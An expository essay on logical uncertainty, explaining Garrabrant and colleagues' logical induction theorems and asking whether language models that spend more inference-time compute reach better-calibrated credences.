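# Inference-Time Compute in Language Models as Evidence on Whether Beliefs Improve with Deliberation

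## Beliefs that change through thinking alone

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts a person already has. For example, someone who knows the definition of pi could, in principle, calculate whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is even or odd without observing anything in the world, but almost nobody knows the answer offhand. Until they calculate it, a sensible probability (or credence) for them to give to the digit being even is about one half.

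A coin that has landed out of sight also deserves a credence of one half, but someone has to look at it to learn how it fell, because no calculation can help. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the digit and the coin to distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty, which is about facts of the world. It gives the example of a computer running a program that an observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because a hidden coin toss determined the input, or because working out what the program does takes longer than the time available. Thinking longer helps only in the second case.

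Most real questions involve both reasoning and observation. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of a claim that then had plenty of evidence but no proof. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the assistance of Anthropic's AI system Claude, as Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Finding it required no new observations about the world, but nearly everyone else changed their minds through observation, by reading that the proof had passed its checks. Alpöge wrote it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people compiled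 the code, and several independent programs rechecked an exported copy. Those precautions guard against faulty software, which is an empirical concern.

Thinking can also shift a credence without settling the claim. The other example in the 2016 paper is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within 70 million of each other, and Garrabrant and colleagues asked how much this should raise one's credence in the conjecture. By 2014, other mathematicians had lowered the bound to 246. In 2026 Su Weijie, a statistician and OpenAI researcher, used an internal version of the model GPT-6 Astra to lower it to 186. In an interview by 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, for China Science Daily, Su warned against becoming more confident in the conjecture each time the bound falls. Su explained that even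 with a strong unproved assumption, the current approach can lower the bound only to 6, and a structural obstacle stands between 6 and 2. A string of new theorems may therefore justify only a small rise in credence, and standard probability theory provides no way to work out how small.

### Why a coherent reasoner has nothing to learn

Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. One of those laws concerns implication. If A implies B, then B holds in every situation in which A holds, so B must be at least as probable:

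if A ⇒ B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

Now let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Any statement implies a truth of arithmetic, so (1 + 1 = 2) ⇒ φ, and the law gives P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ). A coherent reasoner is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so they must also be certain of φ. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the denial of φ, and P(φ) must be 0. Before calculating the digit, a sensible person would put the chance of a 7 at about one in ten, but a coherent reasoner cannot. The same argument applies to every theorem, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of them all, however long their proofs. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience.

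It follows that such a reasoner gains nothing by computing. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, works by conditioning on what one has learned. Suppose the reasoner runs a calculation and obtains a theorem T. Its credence in T was already 1, so

P(φ | T) = P(φ and T) / P(T) = P(φ),

and every credence stays where it was. A calculator would be worthless to this reasoner, and so would another hour to think.

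Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967, starting from the usual betting argument for coherence. A person with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that each seem fair to them but together lose money however things turn out (a "Dutch book"). For example, someone whose credence in φ is one tenth will sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if φ is true. If φ is a theorem, the ticket pays in every possible situation, so the seller is guaranteed to lose money. But only somebody who has worked out the digit knows to buy the ticket. The seller has made no mistake that they were in a position to notice, so it seems harsh to call them irrational.

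Some philosophers accept logical omniscience anyway, as an ideal that people fall short of. That view is consistent, but it gives no guidance to people who fall short. For example, two people who haven't calculated a digit might put the probability that it is a 7 at 10% and 90%. Both miss the ideal, and if the digit turns out to be a 7, the reckless guess of 90% was closer. Almost everyone would still say that 10% was the better credence to have before calculating.

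Hacking and others suggested relaxing the law until somebody has proved the implication. This removes the absurd demand but doesn't settle what the credences should be before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that takes a number and returns a number. The claims "on input 7 it returns 0" and "on input 7 it returns 1" cannot both be true. If coherence were required only in the long run, a reasoner could be certain of both claims until the program finished and then switch to the right answer. A good reasoner would see much earlier that the two credences should add up to no more than 1. Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction, which requires credences that no efficient betting strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. This standard applies only to credences, and their algorithm makes no decisions. In particular, it does not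 "think about what to think about".

### Language models that think for longer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, let researchers measure the effect of extra thinking. A model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each additional token takes more computation. Inference-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train the model. Much of it goes into the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many reasoning models have a thinking budget, a limit or effort setting that controls the length of the chain of thought.

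If a model has no search engine or other tool, raising its budget gives it more steps to work with but no new information about the world. It is then in much the same situation as the person calculating digits of pi. Do language models that think for longer reach better credences? And do they behave as if that were their goal, spending more tokens where more thinking helps and stopping where it does not?

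It is not obvious that the extra text should help at all. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, start from just this puzzle, for people as well as machines, and their explanation is that experience comes in overlapping pieces. A learner may often have met A together with B, and B together with C, without ever having met A with C. If A bears on C only by way of B, the missing probability follows from the ones already learned:

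P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B.

Suppose B is true nine times in ten when A is, and C is true eight times in ten when B is true but only one time in ten when B is false. The probability of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A learner that has never seen A and C together and estimates the probability directly, without considering B, can do little better than an even guess. Prystawski and colleagues proved that such a gap between stepwise and direct estimates arises in a simple case, where the variables form a chain and training shows only neighbouring pairs. They then trained language models on samples from artificial networks of 100 variables, showing only some of the variables in each sample, and asked for probabilities linking pairs that had never appeared together. The models' estimates were closer to the true values when they generated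 intermediate variables first, but only if the training samples had grouped together variables that strongly influence one another. These models were trained on artificial data and are very different from chatbots, but they do lack logical omniscience, since they had learned the relationships needed for a better estimate but had to write out the intermediate steps to combine them.

What evidence implies is also a logical question, even when the evidence is empirical. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models' credences with those of an exact Bayesian calculation from the same evidence. It measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. The models' credences were far from the exact answer after only a few pieces of evidence. With reasoning modes switched on, every model improved substantially in an environment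 named 20Q, and the divergence for modern reasoning models was close to zero. The evidence was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from working out more of what it implied.

Other work on belief updating in language models varies the evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) put new evidence in the prompt and found that larger, more capable models revised their credences more closely in line with the theorem. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns of conversation. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden quantities behind the evidence, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. These results show how well models learn from new evidence, but they are weak evidence about the effect of thinking alone, since a poor update could come from misreading the evidence or from too little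 computation. Separating these causes requires holding the question and the evidence fixed and changing only the amount of inference-time compute.

### Scoring a credence

"Better credences" can mean several things, and a model can improve on one without improving on another. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, regardless of confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a model is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the answers it gives with credence 0.8 are correct. Even a knowledgeable forecaster is badly calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen 80% of the time.

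Expected calibration error measures this. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Zero is a perfect score. The Brier score is the mean of (credence − outcome)² over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

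The table applies these measures to an invented model that answers ten questions twice, once with a small thinking budget and once with a large one. Credence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being right.

| Question | Short thinking: credence | Result | Squared error | Long thinking: credence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
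| 2 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.64 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.4 | right | 0.36 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.4 | right | 0.36 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.4 | wrong | 0.16 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.4 | wrong | 0.16 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.4 | wrong | 0.16 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |

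With short thinking, the model gets six of ten answers right. Four of the five answers it gives a credence of 0.8 are correct, as are two of the five it gives 0.4, so confidence matches accuracy in both groups and the expected calibration error is 0. The squared errors add up to 2.00, so the Brier score is 0.20. With long thinking, the model gets seven right but gives every answer a credence of 0.9. Accuracy improves, but the calibration error rises to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and the Brier score to 0.25. After short thinking, a user could rely on the answers at 0.8 and double-check those at 0.4, but after long thinking the user can't use the credences to decide which answers to check.

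The Brier score can improve while the calibration error gets worse. If the model had also got question 9 right after long thinking, its Brier score would have improved from the original 0.20 to 0.17, but its calibration error would have risen from 0 to 0.1. Good calibration also isn't enough by itself. A model that gave 0.6 to every answer and got six of ten right would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24, but its confidence would not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Ten answers are also far too few for a real test, since a model that truly was right nine times in ten would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

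A reasoner with enough computation could reach a Brier score of zero on logical questions about the digits of pi. But nobody can expect to score better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses they have not seen, however long they think.

### What "belief" means for a language model

Researchers who write about the beliefs of language models often mean only a number that summarises how a model answers. They may ask the model to state a probability, or infer one from the probabilities it gives to possible answers or from how often it repeats the same answer. This number can be judged for accuracy and calibration whether or not the model has anything resembling a human conviction. Similarly, "acting as if it wanted" better credences describes a pattern in how a model uses tokens, without implying that the model has desires.

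Even in this thin sense, a model may not have a single credence to report. *From Prompts to Posteriors* elicited probabilities in separate conversations and found that they often broke basic rules. For instance, the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives failed to add up to 1, and a claim could be rated more probable than another claim that it implies. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. What looks like a model's belief is therefore partly a product of the conversation. If a model reports 0.6 on a small thinking budget and 0.8 on a large one, the extra computation may have caused the change, or the change may be no larger than the difference between two conversations on the same budget. To distinguish these explanations, experiments on longer thinking need to repeat the question in several conversations at each budget.

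## How logical induction improves beliefs with computation

Logical induction models a reasoner's thinking as a sequence of days. Each day, the reasoner has more computing time and a longer list of proven statements than the day before, and it assigns new credences. Garrabrant and colleagues assume only that no efficient betting strategy can exploit these credences, and from this they derive theorems about how the credences improve.

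### Proofs, prices and traders

The proven statements come from a deductive process, a sequence of finite lists D₁, D₂, D₃, … in which each list contains everything in the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a common set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a shared database to which mathematicians slowly add machine-checked proofs. The reasoner tries to predict what later lists will contain, giving high credences to statements that will be proved and low credences to statements that will be refuted.

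On day n the reasoner writes its credences in a finite table, Pₙ, and any statement missing from the table has a credence of 0. The table separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even. Until they have counted, their table has no entry for that statement.

On day n, the reasoner has to buy or sell shares in a statement φ for Pₙ(φ) dollars each, so its credence in φ is also the price of a share. A share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If the reasoner's credence in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is 0.98, anyone who doubts the conjecture can sell the reasoner a share for 98 cents.

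Traders place the bets. A trader is a program that takes the day number and produces a trading strategy, which is a formula that turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. The trader doesn't need any information about which statements are true. For example, one trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The two statements always have the same truth value, so the trader profits from any gap between the prices, whatever φ is about.

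Traders must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Their strategies must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price produces only a tiny change in how much they buy or sell.

### When a trader exploits the reasoner

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share each day, and the deductive process first lists the statement on day 10. Before then, nothing on the list rules out the statement being false, so by day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might be worthless. From day 10 onwards, every share is certain to pay $1. By day 100, the trader has spent $50 on shares worth $100. It never has more than $4.50 at risk, but its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

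To define exploitation in general, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world assigns "true" or "false" to each statement, and it is plausible on day n if it agrees with everything in Dₙ and obeys the elementary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value in world W, including cash, of all the trades up to day n. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of values

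{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A trader can achieve this without ever buying a statement that anyone proves. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately, and the reasoner sells shares in φ at 20 cents and shares in ψ at 30 cents. Ten of each cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one set of ten pays out in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

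The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the reasoner. A logical inductor is any sequence of credences that meets this criterion, relative to a given deductive process.

This criterion is weaker than the Dutch book standard, which a single guaranteed loss violates. A trader with one digit of pi written into its program can still make a few cents on that digit. A trader can even win a little every day, provided the winnings have a finite total. If a trader buys one share of the same theorem φ each day, its eventual profit is the sum of the daily gaps 1 − Pₙ(φ). If the price on day n is 1 − 1/n², the gaps add up to less than $2, which the criterion permits. If the price is 1 − 1/n, it still tends to $1, but so slowly that the sum of the gaps grows without bound, and the trader exploits the reasoner.

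### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

It is not obvious that any program could meet this standard, because the traders react to the prices. Let χ be the statement that the price of χ today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth a dollar. Otherwise, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at every price. The continuity condition excludes this trader, because a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

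The first part of the algorithm uses this fact to defeat a single trader. Start with any prices V, and let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at those prices, with a negative number for sales. Now adjust each price by adding the order to it, without going below 0 or above 1:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade φ, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and none of these can make money. For example, a trader that orders 0.8 − p shares at price p has its fixed point at p = 0.8, where it orders nothing. A trader that always orders one share pushes the price up to $1.

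The algorithm approximates the fixed point by trying one set of fractional prices after another until it finds a set at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, however the world turns out. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

The second part combines all the efficient traders into one. The algorithm lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, so the list includes each efficient trader at least once. On day n it uses the first n traders on the list. It runs a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on, and scales down any order that could cost a copy more than it has left. These budgets limit each copy's losses, which could otherwise cancel out another trader's profits when the algorithm adds up the orders. In the sum, the copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b).

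Together, the copies can lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b). If any efficient trader could exploit the reasoner, one of that trader's budgeted copies could too. The other copies' losses would be too small to cancel that copy's unlimited profit, so the combined trader would also make an unlimited profit. But each day the algorithm uses the fixed-point method to set prices that keep the combined trader's total gain below $1. So no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner, and the algorithm is a logical inductor.

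The credences improve because money moves between traders. Traders whose rules match a real pattern make profits, which let them place larger orders and so move prices further, while the others run through their budgets. Each day, the algorithm also adds a trader, lengthens the list of theorems and tightens the tolerance on prices. It is extremely slow because it searches for prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. Their theorems hold for every logical inductor, however it computes its credences.

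### Credences that settle, and credences that run ahead of proof

The convergence theorem concerns a single statement over time. For every statement φ, the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞

exists. In other words, the reasoner eventually makes up its mind. To see why, suppose its credence in φ fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it each time the price rose above 60 cents, making at least 20 cents per cycle. It would never have more than 40 cents at risk, so it would exploit the reasoner.

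The limit of one share matters because a trader that bought ten shares in the first cycle, a hundred in the second, a thousand in the third and so on would still profit from every completed cycle, but could lose an unlimited amount. The full proof replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual ones to keep the strategy continuous.

Similar arguments show that the limiting credences are coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the axioms refute. A logical inductor therefore reaches only in the limit the logical omniscience that standard probability theory requires from the start.

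Convergence alone is a modest achievement. A program could give every statement a credence of 0 and change it to 1 whenever a proof turned up. Provability induction is more demanding. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that an efficient program can write out one after another, however hard they are to prove. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the statements are all refutable, Pₙ(φₙ) → 0. Suppose a slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms don't prove this general rule. Let φₙ be the statement that it returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Writing φₙ down is easy, but proving it requires running the program, and the proof may not appear until long after day n. The theorem implies that for large enough n, the reasoner's credence in φₙ is still close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's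 unproved results to start trusting new ones before working through their proofs.

A simple trader enforces this. Suppose Pₙ(φₙ) were below 0.95 on infinitely many days. The trader waits for such a day, buys one share for less than 95 cents, waits for the proof, and gains more than 5 cents. Then it starts again. It never holds more than one unproven share, so its risk stays limited while its profit grows without limit. The same argument works for 0.99 or any other number below 1.

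Here the reasoner gets better at judging φₙ mainly by learning from earlier cases in the same sequence. However, its credence that the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on *every* input settles below 1, because the axioms do not prove that claim. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a computable method with coherent limiting credences cannot always become certain of a general claim as its instances accumulate.

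### Credences that match frequencies and each other

Many sequences mix true and false statements with no pattern that an efficient program could find. Suppose that every efficient way of selecting infinitely many statements from a sequence, including ways that use the reasoner's own credences, selects true ones at the same long-run rate p. The sequence is then pseudorandom with frequency p, and for such a sequence of decidable statements

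Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n → ∞.

The reasoner falls back on the base rate when it can find nothing better.

Recurring calibration applies even to sequences that are not pseudorandom. Choose two numbers a and b, such as 0.75 and 0.85, and look only at the statements whose credence lay between them on their own day. Let wᵢ be 1 for those statements and 0 for the rest (with a gradual change near a and b), and let Thm(φᵢ) be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if not. The share of true statements among the first n is then

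(w₁Thm(φ₁) + … + wₙThm(φₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the weights sum to infinity and this share converges, its limit is between a and b. So in the long run, about 80% of statements given a credence of about 0.8 are true. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range from a to b infinitely often.

A sensible reasoner can look badly calibrated if the share of true statements never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence that comes in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a cluster make the same claim, that some very late digit of pi is even. If nobody can predict the digits, 0.5 is the right credence for each statement. But each cluster holds about 90% of all the statements so far, so at the end of any cluster the share of true statements is either at least about 90% or at most about 10%. Anyone who checked calibration at that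 point would conclude that the reasoner was far off. The same can happen with a real test if many of its questions depend on the same fact.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner could improve its record at 0.8 by giving that credence to a few statements it was sure of. Unbiasedness from feedback closes this loophole for sequences where the answers arrive in time. It allows any efficient rule, including one that uses the reasoner's credences, to choose the weights wᵢ. The rule must select infinitely many statements, spaced so that an efficient program can work out each answer before the reasoner has to give its credence in the next. Then

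(w₁(P₁(φ₁) − Thm(φ₁)) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − Thm(φₙ))) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → 0.

Each term in the top line is a credence minus the truth value, so no such rule can pick out statements on which the reasoner is, on average, too confident or too doubtful. A rule that selects single statements from clusters far enough apart meets the condition, and the 0.5 credences are unbiased on the statements it selects.

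The next theorem concerns statements that stand in a known logical relation. Suppose that, for each n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the statements φₙ¹, …, φₙᵏ is true. Then

Pₙ(φₙ¹) + … + Pₙ(φₙᵏ) → 1.

In the slow program example, a reasoner that cannot run the program by day n might assign credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the outputs 0, 1 and 2 on input n. Its credences could not stay at 0.5 each for every n. The result rules out a reasoner that stays certain of two incompatible outputs until the program finishes, but it does not require the highest credence to go to the right output. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to other linear relations. For example, if exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, the seven credences eventually add up to about 3.

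### What the reasoner expects to believe later

Since its credences change as it computes, a logical inductor can also have expectations about its own future credences. Let m be some day after n, chosen by a rule that is easy enough to compute, and let Eₙ be the reasoner's expectation on day n. For any efficiently written sequence of statements,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)] → 0 as n → ∞.

Garrabrant and colleagues use "no expected net update" to describe the martingale property, the condition that a reasoner's average later credence, given its present one, equals the present one. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.6 today and thinks that by next week it is equally likely to be at 0.9 or at 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the reasoner already has grounds to move there today.

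Under standard probability theory, you can't expect new evidence to move your belief in a particular direction. A detective who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will point to Miss Scarlet should already suspect her today. Logical induction extends this principle to changes that come from thinking. The criterion also limits patterns that only an outsider notices. If an efficient rule could keep finding statements whose prices were about to rise, a trader could profit by buying them now and selling them later. The Martingale Score applies the same idea to language models by testing whether a model's starting credence predicts how that credence will change.

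Under no expected net update, a reasoner could still regard its future changes of mind as pure noise. The self-trust theorem excludes that. Roughly, for any threshold p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

Suppose the reasoner now thinks φ unlikely. Asked how likely φ would be if its own later credence were going to exceed 0.95, it would still answer at least 0.95. In the exact version, 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if not, and Ind(x > p) rises gradually from 0 to 1 as x passes p. The theorem is then that

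Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)] ≥ p × Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)],

up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

The theorem uses a gradual threshold because of statements like χ. If φ is the statement that the reasoner's later credence in φ will be below 0.5, then learning that this credence will be 0.5 or more proves φ false, and the reasoner would be wrong to defer to that credence. The gradual threshold avoids this problem by giving the reasoner only approximate information about its later credence.

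*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an ideal reasoner who expects her beliefs about a hard problem to become more accurate. The self-trust theorem proves something weaker, that the reasoner defers to its later credences. It contains no measure of accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the error in those credences will fall.

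A short calculation connects the two. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of p in a statement, expects no net update, and would adopt its later credence Q straight away if it learned what Q was going to be. By its own lights, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) if it stops now. If it continues, the expected score is

E[Q(1 − Q)] = p(1 − p) − Var(Q),

where Var(Q) is the variance of the later credence. The variance cannot be negative, so such a reasoner never expects further thinking to make its score worse. The expected gain is exactly the variance, which depends on how far the reasoner expects its credence to move. If it expects to end up where it started, it expects to gain nothing. Self-trust does not supply this number, which a reasoner would need in order to calculate the value of computation and decide whether another hour of thinking is worth the cost.

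### The history of one digit

An early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues uses the example claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7. To apply the theorems, it helps to place this claim in a sequence. Let φₙ be the claim that the 10ⁿth digit is a 7. The draft's example is then φ₁₀₀. Writing φₙ takes almost no time, but known methods for calculating the digit need at least about 10ⁿ steps. A simpler sequence about the nth digit would not work, because an efficient trader could calculate that digit by day n.

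On the first day φ₁₀₀ is probably missing from the table, in which case its credence is 0 because the reasoner has not considered the claim. Once traders start to bet on it, its price may be almost anything. If a trader with a rule that favours 7s pushes the price up to 70 cents, other traders can profit by selling. Over time, traders that price such claims at 10 cents take money from those that price them higher or lower. As long as no efficient rule can find places where a 7 is more likely than elsewhere, the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1, and Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 0.1. We can't tell from the theorem alone whether the price of φ₁₀₀ will be close to 0.1 by day 100.

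The credence may then stay near 0.1 for an enormous number of days. Eventually the deductive process proves what the digit is, and from then on traders can profit steadily from any wrong price. The credence goes to 1 if the digit is a 7 and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose a proof shows whether the digit is odd or even before the digit itself is computed. If the digit is odd, the credence that it is 7 should rise to 0.2, since 7 is one of five odd digits. If it is even, the credence should fall to 0. Before the proof arrives, the two cases are equally likely, so the average later credence is 0.1, the same as the present one. The expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 before the proof and (0.2 × 0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.08 after it. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the later credence.

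Suppose the digit is a 9. The proof that it is odd raises the credence that it is a 7 from 0.1 to 0.2, which raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.04. The reasoner has responded correctly to a valid proof, but its credence in this claim is now further from the truth. The improvement from 0.09 to 0.08 was an average over the possible digits, and none of the theorems implies that every step improves every credence.

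### What the theorems leave open

They also provide no useful rate of improvement. A result such as Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 means that the credences eventually stay within any given margin of 1, but it sets no limit on how many days this takes. A logical inductor remains one even after its credences are changed on any finite number of days.

No better algorithm could remove this problem entirely. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement φ and margin ε, a deadline after which the reasoner's credence in φ must stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then search for a proof of φ while also searching for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the credence is still 1 − ε or less. The first search succeeds if φ is a theorem. Otherwise the credence settles below 1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. The two searches would therefore determine whether any given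 statement is a theorem, which no program can do for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the deadlines are uncomputable for every logical inductor over such a theory. Particular kinds of question might still have good deadlines, but the criterion doesn't identify them.

A logical inductor also doesn't select which questions to work on, and someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture has no way to direct the algorithm towards it. It keeps pricing whatever statements its traders bet on, including statements about any number of digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could allocate computing time, using a logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be related, but they describe this as speculation.

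### Five properties to look for in a real system

The theorems concern infinite sequences, so no finite set of measurements could show whether a real system is a logical inductor. But the theorems do suggest what good thinking would look like in a system that answers the same questions with different amounts of computation.

1. Accuracy rises with computation. Over a large set of questions, longer thinking should produce more right answers and a lower Brier score. Some individual answers will get worse, as the credence about the digit did. This is the finite counterpart of convergence to the truth on provable and refutable statements, and of provability induction.

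2. Credences are calibrated at every stage. Confidence should match accuracy after a little thinking, and also after a lot. A system that has thought only briefly should be less accurate and should have correspondingly modest credences. Recurring calibration and unbiasedness from feedback are the models for this property.

3. Nobody can predict the changes of mind. Given only the credence after short thinking, an observer should be unable to tell whether longer thinking will raise or lower it on average. If credences of 0.8 usually fall to 0.7, the system should have started at 0.7.

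4. Related credences fit together. The credences in a complete set of incompatible answers should add up to 1, and a claim should never get a higher credence than something it implies. The system should manage this before it knows which answer is right.

5. The system correctly expects its later credences to be better. It should defer to the credence it would reach by thinking longer, as the self-trust theorem requires. It should also have a roughly accurate idea of how much its error will fall, which goes beyond the theorem. For instance, it should expect a large improvement on a long multiplication and none on the toss of a coin it cannot see.

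## How language models use extra computation to answer

A logical inductor uses extra computing time to run more traders and process a longer list of theorems. Language models have no such built-in procedure, but their developers have found four main ways to use more computation on a question and often combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chain of thought | A question and a thinking budget | The model writes intermediate text, and each new token can depend on all the text before it | One answer at the end of the chain |
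| Many samples with a vote | The same question, many times over | Separate chains each reach an answer, and a program counts the answers | The most common answer |
| Search with a checker | A question and a way to test answers | The model proposes answers and a checker tests them | An answer that passed, if there is one |
| Long agent run | A goal and a set of tools | The model alternates between writing, using tools and reading the results | A piece of finished work, such as a repaired program |

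### Why a longer chain of thought can help

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at once, using information from earlier positions. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

In a single pass, a language model can do many computations in parallel, but only a few steps that each depend on the one before. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order, but a model that has to answer in one pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. If it can write down the ball's position after each swap, each pass has to handle only one swap.

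Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can, if it writes T intermediate tokens. One can picture each token as recording the output of one gate. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Adding numbers and keeping only the remainder splits easily into parallel parts. The other three tasks probably don't: combining a series of shuffles, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a circuit. On these three, transformers that wrote intermediate tokens succeeded once they had more than a few layers, while those that didn't either needed a very large number of layers or failed.

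How much a chain adds depends on its length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Under a standard assumption about numerical precision, a transformer without a chain can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. A chain that grows only as fast as the logarithm of the input length leaves it in the same class. If the chain can grow as fast as any fixed power of the input length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is also the time limit for traders in logical induction. With no limit on the chain's length, a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can.

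In the proofs, the transformer uses the chain as memory while imitating a simple computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol at the computer's current position, it adds up the past moves to get that position, looks for the last time the computer was there, and reads off the symbol written then.

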